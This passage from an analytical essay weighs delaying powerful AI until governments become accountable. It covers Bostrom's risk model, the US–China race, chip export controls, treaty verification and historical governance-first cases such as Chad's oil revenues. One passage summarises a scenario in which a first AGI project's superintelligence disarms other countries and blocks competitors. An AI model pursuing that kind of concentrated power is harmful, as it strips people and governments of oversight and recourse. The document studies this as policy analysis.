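Life under a permanent dictatorship could also be worse than death, especially if that life lasted for centuries. But under the original assumption of 1,400-year lives, waiting twenty years would be better than going ahead only if a year under the dictatorship did at least about 1.25 times as much harm as a good year does good. That is conceivable for people the regime tortured, but harder to believe of a whole population.

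### The 1,400-year assumption

The last row of the table shows how much the argument depends on very long lives. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, going ahead would give 48 expected years, and both reforms would give more. The risk would need to fall by only a third of a percentage point a year to justify waiting, and a perfect reform would be worth a wait of up to about 37 years.

Bostrom's estimate that people could live about 1,400 years assumes that superintelligence would stop human ageing. He considers the figure cautious because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has yet stopped human ageing, so the estimate should not settle public policy by itself. AI that only matched skilled people would still count as powerful, but it might fall well short of the medicine Bostrom has in mind. He considers a smaller gain in lifespan when he compares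 developing superintelligence now with never developing it, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33%.

Slow drug approval leaves the yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting at about 1.9 points. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, so cures might not reach patients until long after the AI that found them. Fewer people alive today would live to benefit, but building the AI a year later would still delay every later cure by a year.

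Medical progress that doesn't need powerful AI could greatly reduce the number of people who die during a long wait. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, available soon, that slows age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, and waiting that long might lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years would now. Supporters of a halt who want to keep specialised medical AI therefore have a good answer to the objection that delay kills people, but it depends on specialised tools producing most of the benefits, which nobody can guarantee.

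### Consent and fairness

The model adds up years of life but leaves out whether people agreed to the gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, objects strongly to this. He argues that most people would be appalled if asked how large a chance of death they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

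Bostrom takes some account of people's dislike of risk. He observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so he counts each extra year as worth a little less than the one before. This makes the best delays somewhat longer. In one case with a starting risk of 20%, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. But the calculation still makes the choice on people's behalf, and Haggstrom objects that they should make it themselves.

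A global vote would probably take far less time than reforming courts and regulators, but even a perfectly informed vote would not make the government that received the AI accountable. Consent could therefore justify a much shorter wait than the institutions-first claim requires.

Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch is more likely to be in their interest. A healthy 20-year-old, by contrast, could wait twenty years for a safer launch and probably still be alive. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best launch date is earlier than one based on averages.

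This argument is fair to the sick and the poor only if they get the treatment. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain far more, but leaves these questions outside the paper. These questions are central to the institutions-first side, because accountable government is one of the main ways to make sure that a new cure reaches people who cannot pay for it. The same differences in age are also a reason to check who chooses the date, since an elderly leader might gain personally from a launch that is far too early for most of the country.

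### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom's model covers only people alive today. This is surprising, because his earlier work did much to persuade people to care about the distant future. In a 2003 paper on the opportunity cost of delayed technology, he argued that even very long delays could be right if they lowered existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future. He summarises that argument in the 2026 paper but leaves a full analysis of it for later.

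The difference comes from what is lost in a year of waiting. About 2.5% of the people alive today die each year, and they would miss the benefits. If humanity survives, however, people born later can still have them. When future generations are counted, the loss from waiting is mainly the chance that something else destroys humanity first, plus a small loss from starting the better future later.

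Suppose the chance of a disaster during the wait were 0.1% a year. The risk from AI would then need to fall by only about 0.08 percentage points a year to justify waiting, instead of 1.9, and the twenty-year reform would easily meet that threshold. Humanity would have a 93% chance of a good future if it waited for the reform, allowing for disasters in the meantime, and an 80% chance if it went ahead now. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two risks. It still found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

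This is the best answer supporters of waiting have to Bostrom's short delays, but it applies only to lasting harm. If an entrenched government fell after 200 years, it would have done terrible harm to those who lived under it, but humanity would have lost only a small part of a long future. The argument also requires people who are dying now to give up a possible cure for the sake of people who may never exist. Someone who thinks morality is about making existing people better off, rather than bringing more people into existence, can reasonably reject that sacrifice.

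### How a badly run pause can backfire

All these calculations assume that a wait achieves its purpose and then ends. Bostrom lists many ways it might not, so he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Some of them would directly worsen the problem the institutions-first side wants to solve. A government might exempt national security from the pause, which would move AI work from companies to the armed forces, with less openness, less democratic oversight and a higher risk of a coup. It might also build a powerful system to enforce the pause and later use it against its own citizens. In the waiting rule, *P* would then rise during the wait, so each year of delay would make things worse, and lives would be lost as well.

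A pause could also come too early. If nothing seemed to improve, people might be less willing to pause again when it would help more. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended. Institutions that had spent years preparing for gradual change would then have had no practice with the systems in between.

A temporary wait might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always decides to go in a minute later. This could happen even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer a wait of a few decades, then by the time the date arrives, a new group will have replaced them and will have its own reasons to delay the launch. For future generations, a permanent ban could be a loss comparable to some of the disasters it was meant to prevent.

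The length of the delay also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its head start for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, far too short even for the four-year reform. A government could impose a longer wait, but work might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. People in the country that paused would then wait for the benefits of powerful AI while remaining exposed to its dangers.

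## Judging whether rival countries would wait too

The race objection is that if democracies wait for better institutions, authoritarian states will get powerful AI first. For example, the United States could stop building powerful AI, spend four years repairing its courts and regulators, and end up with a government that answers to the public. But if China built powerful AI in the meantime, that government might have little left to decide.

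Supporters of waiting cannot easily dismiss this objection, because it relies on their own fear that powerful AI is most dangerous in the hands of rulers whom nobody can remove. If waiting gives the lead to the Chinese Communist Party, it looks self-defeating. The Party could use AI to make its rule permanent at home, and then to coerce the countries that waited.

### Amodei's version and Trump's

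In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore proposes pacing its development in three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

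On this view, the race limits how long a democracy can wait but does not rule out slowing down. President Trump went further and rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". He also thought winning would help deal with the risks.

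Trump's argument works only if the winner stays in control of what it has built and uses it well. Americans would gain little from beating China if their own president then used the AI to become impossible to remove. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the belief, common in Washington, that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. A government can oppress its own people without threatening other countries, so China's lack of democracy does not prove that it would use AI against them. But a serious chance of coercion is enough for the race objection, because a country that had fallen far behind could not easily correct its mistake.

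### A condition that China will not meet

Any proposal to pause AI has to deal with rival countries, but waiting for accountable government adds a difficulty, because the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up its monopoly on power to meet that condition. China could keep developing AI if the wait applied only to democracies, and a wait that applied to every country would last until China became a democracy, which may never happen.

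Supporters could instead let each country go ahead once its own institutions were ready. Denmark might qualify immediately and the United States after some reforms, while China would have to wait for as long as the Communist Party ruled. No Chinese government would sign a treaty with those terms, so other countries would have to force China to wait or deny it the hardware it needed.

China would agree to wait only for something its rulers also want. They have good reasons to want AI that obeys its operators and doesn't help terrorists make weapons. A treaty could therefore make safety the condition for ending a joint wait, and democracies could use the time to reform themselves. But the treaty wouldn't require them to, and the wait might end with their institutions no better than before.

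### The race as a stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, are more hopeful about joint restraint. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they describe two nested races, one between AI companies and one between Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials oppose binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win, so ending the race between countries would also remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

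Landemore and Tang think the choice between waiting and racing is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others. For AI, the stag is development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

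The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a country would have to trust its rival in order to wait. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to one country, and the other country faces the same choice.

| | The other country waits | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country waits | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 6 | 6 |

Neither country gains by switching alone, whether both are waiting or both are racing. A country's best choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that the other will wait. Waiting is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6, so a country should wait only if *p* is above 60%.

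Verification can lower that figure. If inspectors discover early that one country is racing, the other can start again before it is hopelessly behind. Suppose this raises the value of waiting alone from 0 to 3. A country should then wait if

10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 6

which is true when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If better inspections raised the value of waiting alone to 5, the figure would fall to 20%. Each country has to be confident enough in the other, however, so it does not help if the United States trusts China but China doesn't trust the United States.

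### When trust is not enough

These numbers help Landemore and Tang's argument because racing is worth only 6 even when the other country waits. A country that raced alone would probably end up far ahead, and its leaders might value that at much more than 6. If racing alone were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would be better both when the other country waited (12 against 10) and when it raced (6 against 0), so neither country would have a reason to wait, even if it completely trusted the other to do so.

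The game the two countries are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is to whoever builds it. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. A president who thinks the warnings concern "things that won't happen", as Trump put it, has much less reason to give up a lead. Convincing evidence that developers could lose control of AI would therefore make it easier to get both countries to wait, even though such evidence has nothing to do with accountability.

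Inspections can also help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to resume racing, in which case both countries get 6. A country that cheats while the other waits then gets 12 − 6*d* on average. If *d* is more than one-third, this is less than the 10 it would get by waiting too, so even quite unreliable inspections could turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt.

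The countries would still need to trust each other a lot. With a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time, a country should wait only if it is at least 86% sure that the other will too. If early warning also raises the value of waiting alone to 3, it needs to be at least 75% sure.

### How far chips can hold a rival back

A country that does not trust its rival can try to slow it down instead. In testimony to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their large advantage in computing power lets them do so. The company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. If democracies can control how fast China advances, they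 can wait longer themselves without losing their lead.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this workaround, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

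Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts some American companies.

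China seems to be much further behind in chips than in AI models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

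Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% in Stanford University's annual AI Index. That doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

A seven-month lead covers about a seventh of a four-year reform. If the United States stopped today and China kept up its pace, China would reach the current American level in the middle of 2027. For the United States to finish the reform before China caught up, chip controls would have to slow China to about a seventh of its current pace.

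That might be more plausible than it seems, because Chinese developers have relied on American chips and can learn from American models, and a pause combined with the new rule would reduce their access to both. But they would still have access to what is already public. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

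American export controls will also matter much less if China succeeds in developing its own chips. Bessent noted that as China tried to do this, its companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy.

American policy has been unstable too. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips, and the November rule tightened the controls again. A wait that relied on these controls would depend on the goodwill of the executive branch, the part of the government whose accountability has weakened most.

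### Talks, inspections and treaties

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI, though not on limiting its development. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the talks were meant to help the two countries share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account, reported by AsiaOne.

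These steps could build trust, but neither country could use them to find out whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model. Amodei's embedded evaluators might reveal this, and OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising to give evaluators access. Landemore and Tang welcome this but argue that evaluators cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government, if companies engage them and they apply the companies' own definitions of risk. They want a witness that every side finds credible, and propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

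Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, have proposed a full treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The restrictions would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks. Verification is central to the proposal because the two governments don't trust each other.

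Limits on training would be easier to verify than limits on research. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could measure. Research may need only a few people with a good idea and some ordinary computers. Neither government has announced that it will let the other's inspectors into its data centres, so even the verification of training limits remains untested between them.

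### The risk of an oppressive enforcer

If rivals did agree to wait, checking that they kept the agreement would become harder the longer it lasted. Suppose the cost of training a given AI system halves every year. A system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $60 million after four years, $1 million after ten and $1,000 after twenty. Inspectors who began by visiting a limited number of large data centres would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

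They would also have to do this everywhere, since any country that broke the agreement could become extremely rich. Governments have tried for years to close tax havens, with limited success, and the rewards from powerful AI would be far greater. An authority able to stop every country, company and research group from building it indefinitely might need the surveillance powers of a police state. No electorate could vote that authority out, so the world would have created the kind of entrenched, unaccountable government that waiting was meant to prevent.

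A treaty could slow the fall in costs by restricting research and chip development, which is one advantage of a plan like that of Scher and colleagues. But stopping people from improving algorithms would mean policing what they study and publish, which would make the oppressive enforcer more likely. A better answer is to keep the wait short. In the example, the system would still cost around $60 million after four years, so inspectors could concentrate on large projects.

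Landemore and Tang also argue that slowing AI does not require a single world power, because countries in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will wait, not coercion. This argument holds only if the countries are in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to punish cheating, although each country could do that by resuming its own AI programme.

Going ahead could produce an unaccountable world authority too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, describes how the first project to build AGI could become one. The project's board would decide what the AGI obeyed. If the AGI then rapidly improved itself into superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a competitor. It could give that power back, but nobody could force it to. This depends on an extremely fast and concentrated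 burst of progress, which may not happen. Still, the risk of an oppressive world government is a reason to prefer racing only if a halt is more likely to create one.

Forethought suggests that several democracies run the first AGI project together under a temporary agreement, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but authoritarian governments would get little formal power.

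The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to leaving such decisions to one group of countries. It calls for a United Nations process on verification, and a body with broader legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give a voice to people outside the coalition who also face the risks. But it would be an uncomfortable solution for those who want accountable institutions first, because the body would answer to the world's governments, many of which are not accountable to their own people.

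### Versions of the claim that survive

The race objection is a decisive reason not to require every country to wait until every government is accountable. Authoritarian governments would not agree to wait, and enforcing the wait for decades could require the kind of power it was meant to prevent. A one-sided wait of several years also looks unwise while the American lead is about seven months, unless chip controls work far better than they have so far.

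A country with a lead of a few months could still use it to pass specific laws, such as one letting inspectors see what AI companies have built. It would have to prepare them in advance, because Congress rarely moves that fast. A longer joint wait could also work if inspectors could verify it and it ended on a condition that China might accept, such as safety. Democracies would then have to work on accountability during the wait, which could end before they achieved it.

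The race is a much weaker argument against limits on how governments use AI at home. A country does not fall behind China by refusing to automate its police or by banning AI surveillance of the opposition. Limits on military AI are harder to justify, since an army that relies on human soldiers might lose to one that doesn't. If the agreement between Trump and Xi became a rule that both sides could verify, each could keep people in its chain of command with less fear of losing a war. But one person may be enough to satisfy a rule that requires human involvement, so a president who personally ordered machines to clear a parliament might not be breaking it.

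## Comparing four earlier attempts to put governance first

No country has made powerful AI wait for better government, so evidence on such a wait has to come from other fields. People have tried to put governance first for gene splicing, gene-edited babies, artificial cooling of the planet and an oilfield in Chad. Gene splicing is the only case in which the condition was met and the work resumed under rules.

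### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into living cells. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper. He chaired a packed hearing in June and asked the scientists whether people like them ever had accidents. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, he hoped for a two-year moratorium.

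Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that on 7 July the city council voted 5 to 4 to give him a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only the more dangerous experiments, those for which the federal guidelines required the two strictest levels of containment.

The council also wanted a board to review the research. Some people suggested filling it with supporters and opponents of the experiments, plus a few neutral citizens. In a letter to the council, the city manager rejected that idea because he thought it would set the members against each other (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose a panel of lay citizens instead. The panel could ask for the laboratory's designs, seek advice from officials and respond to residents' questions.

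The board had eight members, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. In January 1977 it recommended to the council that the research go ahead with extra precautions. Vellucci asked for the moratorium to be extended by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30. On 7 February the council unanimously adopted the board's proposals. Even Vellucci voted for them, The Harvard Crimson reported that month in *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The vote made the federal guidelines local law and added requirements of the city's own (City of Cambridge, 1977). Later accounts of the moratorium's length range from six to nine months, but judging by the dates of the votes, it lasted seven.

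The short deadline mattered because Vellucci had to win the argument again each time it expired. Research would restart automatically unless a majority voted to extend the halt. The board's question was also one that eight ordinary people could answer in a few months. They had to decide whether these experiments were safe enough to do in their city, and under what rules.

The city had to enforce the halt against only two universities, both within its borders. Scientists elsewhere could carry on, so Cambridge could not have stopped the technology even if it had wanted to. No one required the council to become more accountable before the work resumed. Cambridge shows that an elected body can quickly create a new way for the public to examine a technology, but this is much easier than repairing a national government.

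The rules soon needed review. In November 1980 the council revived the board, dormant since 1977, to study companies that wanted to use DNA techniques in manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Harvard, meanwhile, had grown tired of local control and wanted the federal government to set the standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

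### Edited babies and "broad societal consensus"

Heritable gene editing changes sperm, eggs or embryos, so a child's descendants may inherit the change. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held an international summit on gene editing in Washington. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *International Summit on Human Gene Editing*, the organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing to create a pregnancy until scientists understood its safety and effectiveness much better and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

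The organisers also wanted proper regulatory oversight. In a passage quoted in Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*, they judged that no proposed use met these criteria and recommended revisiting the question regularly as science and opinion changed.

"Broad societal consensus" is hard to define because the organisers did not specify whether it had to exist in one country or the whole world, or how large a majority would be enough. They also had no power to stop anyone and could only tell other scientists what they thought was responsible.

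In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make children resistant to HIV. Most scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The consensus condition made it obvious that he had acted without permission, but only the Chinese state could punish him, and it did so after the girls were born.

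The second summit's organisers still thought clinical trials were too risky, but wanted to define a pathway towards them. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including the geneticist Eric Lander, called instead for a global moratorium of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, justified the decision openly and found broad consensus among its own people. This condition was easier to judge than one requiring global consensus. In 2025, three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium.

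The science has continued to advance. In June 2026, The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported on work with base editing, a newer technique that is often better than earlier methods and may make it possible to engineer embryos. In October, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). The organisers of the first summit had asked for much the same thing eleven years earlier.

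South Africa shows how a national body can become the judge. Its National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable genome editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that this consultation began in October 2026 with a meeting in Pretoria, where participants discussed whether and when the country should allow the practice.

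This long wait has probably done patients little harm so far. The organisers of the 2015 summit found few cases in which heritable editing would have a compelling benefit. They also did not try to stop gene therapies that change only a patient's own cells, and those have advanced quickly. South African trials include therapies for haemophilia, and in 2025 doctors elsewhere used base editing to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder. A halt on powerful AI that exempted specialised medical tools would follow the same approach but give up far more benefits.

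### Cooling the planet without a world government

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by releasing tiny particles from aircraft high in the atmosphere. *Solar Geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody could govern this on a planetary scale in an inclusive and just way "within the current international political system", and therefore calls on governments to agree not to use the technology.

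This case's reasoning is the closest of the four to the institutions-first claim. Biermann and colleagues' main objection would remain even if the particles worked exactly as intended. Somebody would still have to choose the temperature, and the countries with the most aircraft and money would probably have the most say. A country that lost its rains as a result would have no reliable way to make those countries stop. Supporters of waiting for accountable government have the same worry about obedient AI.

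Under the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which remains a proposal, governments would not fund the development of the technology, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy systems that others had developed, or support geoengineering in international institutions. The ban on patents would cover supporting technology, such as modified aircraft. Hulme writes in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* that more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars launched the campaign for the agreement.

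The most obvious reply is that climate change will continue in the meantime. Tulip (2022), in *The essay Solar geoengineering*, a post to a geoengineering mailing list, argues that cutting emissions will do nothing to stop the pole from melting, and that the proposal would delay any real remedy until after the climate had passed dangerous tipping points. The post is angry and gives no evidence for its claim about emission cuts, which would at least limit further warming. But cuts would not quickly undo past warming, so a critic can fairly ask Biermann and colleagues to compare unfairly governed geoengineering with unfairly governed climate change, rather than with a stable climate.

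Critics can also object that the standard is too high. The international system doesn't govern trade, nuclear weapons or carbon emissions in a just and inclusive way either. If unfair governance is enough to rule out a technology, it would rule out much of what countries already do. Biermann and colleagues can reasonably answer that refusing a new danger is easier than removing an old one. They can add that no country could opt out of geoengineering's effects, because the world has only one climate. The answer is weaker if geoengineering would mostly reduce a danger that already exists.

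Another objection is that governments will know little about the side effects if they fund no development and allow no outdoor experiments. A government facing a deadly series of heatwaves might then rush to use the technology anyway. Supporters of the agreement can reply with the other half of the Collingridge dilemma, that the technology would be hard to control once developed, because researchers and patent holders would press for deployment. Scientists could still use computer models, though models may miss problems that only an experiment would reveal.

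An agreement would restrain the countries that take fairness seriously, while those that don't could refuse to sign and go ahead. This is a form of the race objection, but it is less serious for geoengineering. A programme large enough to cool the planet would be hard to hide, and it would have to continue for years, so other countries would have time to respond. It also wouldn't give the country that ran it an army or industry that could dominate its rivals.

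A ban may also not be fairer to poor countries. They are often the hottest and have the least money for adapting to heat, so some might want the technology. It would also be unfair for richer countries to end research before poor ones could learn whether it would help them. Biermann and colleagues could answer that poor countries would have little control over how others used the technology. That may be true, but it is a reason to give those countries a decisive vote, and they could vote for or against a ban.

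Finally, a critic can object that the ban has no clear end. The word "current" suggests that geoengineering might become acceptable under a better international system. But a system that is fair to everyone could take generations to build, if it can be built at all, and nobody is responsible for declaring that it exists. The institutions-first claim has the same weakness, although its condition is less demanding in one respect, because a single country could make its own government accountable. Biermann and colleagues' objection applies to every country until the whole system changes.

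### Oil money in Chad

Cambridge and the gene editing summit asked people to pause. In Chad, the World Bank let the work go ahead while it tried to build the controls.

Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, with output of about a dollar a day per person and a long history of civil conflict. A consortium led by ExxonMobil wanted to develop three oilfields in the south and pipe the oil more than 1,000 kilometres to the coast of Cameroon. The World Bank Group agreed in 2000 to provide about 9% of the expected cost. Its influence was far greater than its share of the funding, because the companies and commercial banks had said they would go ahead only with an international development agency as a partner.

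The Bank used this influence to demand controls on the money. *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, 2009) describes how they worked. The oil companies paid Chad's royalties and dividends into an account in London. Under a 1999 Chadian law, 10% went into a savings fund for future generations. A small share of the rest went to the oil-producing region, and most of the remainder went to "priority sectors" such as health, education and transport.

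A committee of nine had to approve the spending. It included a supreme court judge, two members of parliament and four representatives of civil society, but it could not enforce its decisions. The World Bank later used the committee's collapse as an example of premature load-bearing.

An early warning came in August 2000, when Chad spent much of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The government pointed out that the agreement did not cover the bonus.

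The oil began to flow in late 2003, earlier than planned, and its price then rose sharply. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil. In 2005 the government asked the Bank to let it change the law. When the Bank refused, Chad changed it anyway on 29 December. It abolished the savings fund, spent the $36 million in it and added security, justice and territorial administration to the list of priority sectors, which then covered almost everything the state did.

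Removing the president became harder in the same year. President Idriss Déby had repeatedly promised to respect the two-term limit, but a 2005 referendum abolished it, and he won a third term in 2006 in an election the opposition boycotted. Oil may not have caused this, but it arrived as voters were losing one of their few protections.

The Bank responded within days, announcing on 6 January 2006 that it would withhold new loans and grants and suspend payments of about $124 million, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). It also froze the London account, but the consortium stopped paying into it for a time at the government's request. One person told the evaluators that the arrangement for protecting the revenue had proved flimsy.

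In July 2006 Chad and the World Bank made a new deal, under which Chad would spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors. In 2007 it managed about 58%, mainly because military spending had risen steeply. The Bank then asked Chad to repay its loans early. In September 2008 Chad paid back all $65.7 million, about twelve days' revenue at that year's rate, and the Bank withdrew from Chad's oil sector. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for lending to companies, stayed to monitor the project's environmental and social effects.

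The evaluators found that the pipeline succeeded technically and financially, but that the programme failed in its main aim of reducing poverty and improving government. Between 2000 and 2007, Chad got worse on every major indicator of governance, while Africa as a whole improved slightly. More people had clean water, but child mortality rose.

The evaluators mainly blamed the government's lack of commitment. The government blamed the war in neighbouring Darfur and rebel attacks on Chad's capital in 2006 and 2008. Those attacks were real and expensive, but the government had bought military equipment in 2000, before the Darfur war began.

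### Would waiting have worked in Chad?

Campaigners had argued that the Bank should wait until Chad could manage its oil money, but the evaluators disagreed. They found it hard to imagine that two or three more years would have been enough to build the necessary institutions, since six years of earlier efforts had achieved little. They were also almost certain that the companies would have built the pipeline without the Bank, perhaps a year or two later, with weaker protection for the environment and less money for health and schools.

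This answer is only partly convincing. The evaluators' confidence that the pipeline would have gone ahead depends on the rise in oil prices after 2000, which few people foresaw. When the Bank made its decision, the companies still claimed to need the Bank, so a refusal might have delayed the project for longer. Chad also lacked the working, tested controls on public spending that the evaluators concluded, elsewhere in their report, a country should have before a large increase in revenue.

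These findings suggest that the campaigners were right about what Chad needed, and that the Bank may have been right that it could not make anyone wait that long. The institutions-first claim has the same problem, because courts and audit offices may need twenty years of work and anyone who wants to go ahead sooner needs only one willing partner.

Waiting might not have revealed the main problem either. President Déby supported the revenue law in public and told the World Bank's president so in person. Chad also had a fairly good record of carrying out economic reforms. The evaluators could not think of any further proof of commitment the Bank might have asked for, and thought the only real test came when the money began to arrive. A government that looks ready for powerful AI might likewise behave very differently after getting it.

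### The Extractive Industries Review

While the Chad project was under way, the World Bank faced the broader question of whether to wait for better governance. After criticism from campaigners, its president, James Wolfensohn, promised a review of the Bank's work in oil, gas and mining. Emil Salim, a former environment minister of Indonesia, led the review. His team held workshops on several continents, commissioned research and visited projects, including the one in Chad.

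Salim's final report for the Extractive Industries Review, *Striking a Better Balance*, came out in December 2003, soon after Chad's oil began to flow. He concluded that extractive industries could help the poor, but only where government was good enough, social and environmental policies were effective, and companies and officials respected human rights. Elsewhere, he wrote, the Bank should help countries improve their institutions and should not promote more extraction until they had.

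This is very close to the institutions-first claim, applied to oil and mines rather than AI. Salim also described adequate governance. A government should be willing to publish its revenues and let independent auditors check them. It should have a sound rule of law, a fair way to share money between regions and an environmental agency independent of the mining ministry. The country should not be at war or at high risk of war, and communities should be able to take an informed part in decisions that affect them.

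Salim did not set a pass mark for most of these criteria. He wanted the Bank to develop them openly with everyone affected and adapt them to each project's size. He was stricter about war, and thought the parts of the Bank that support companies should never back a project in an area at high risk of armed conflict. Chad, with its history of civil war, might well have failed that test in 2000.

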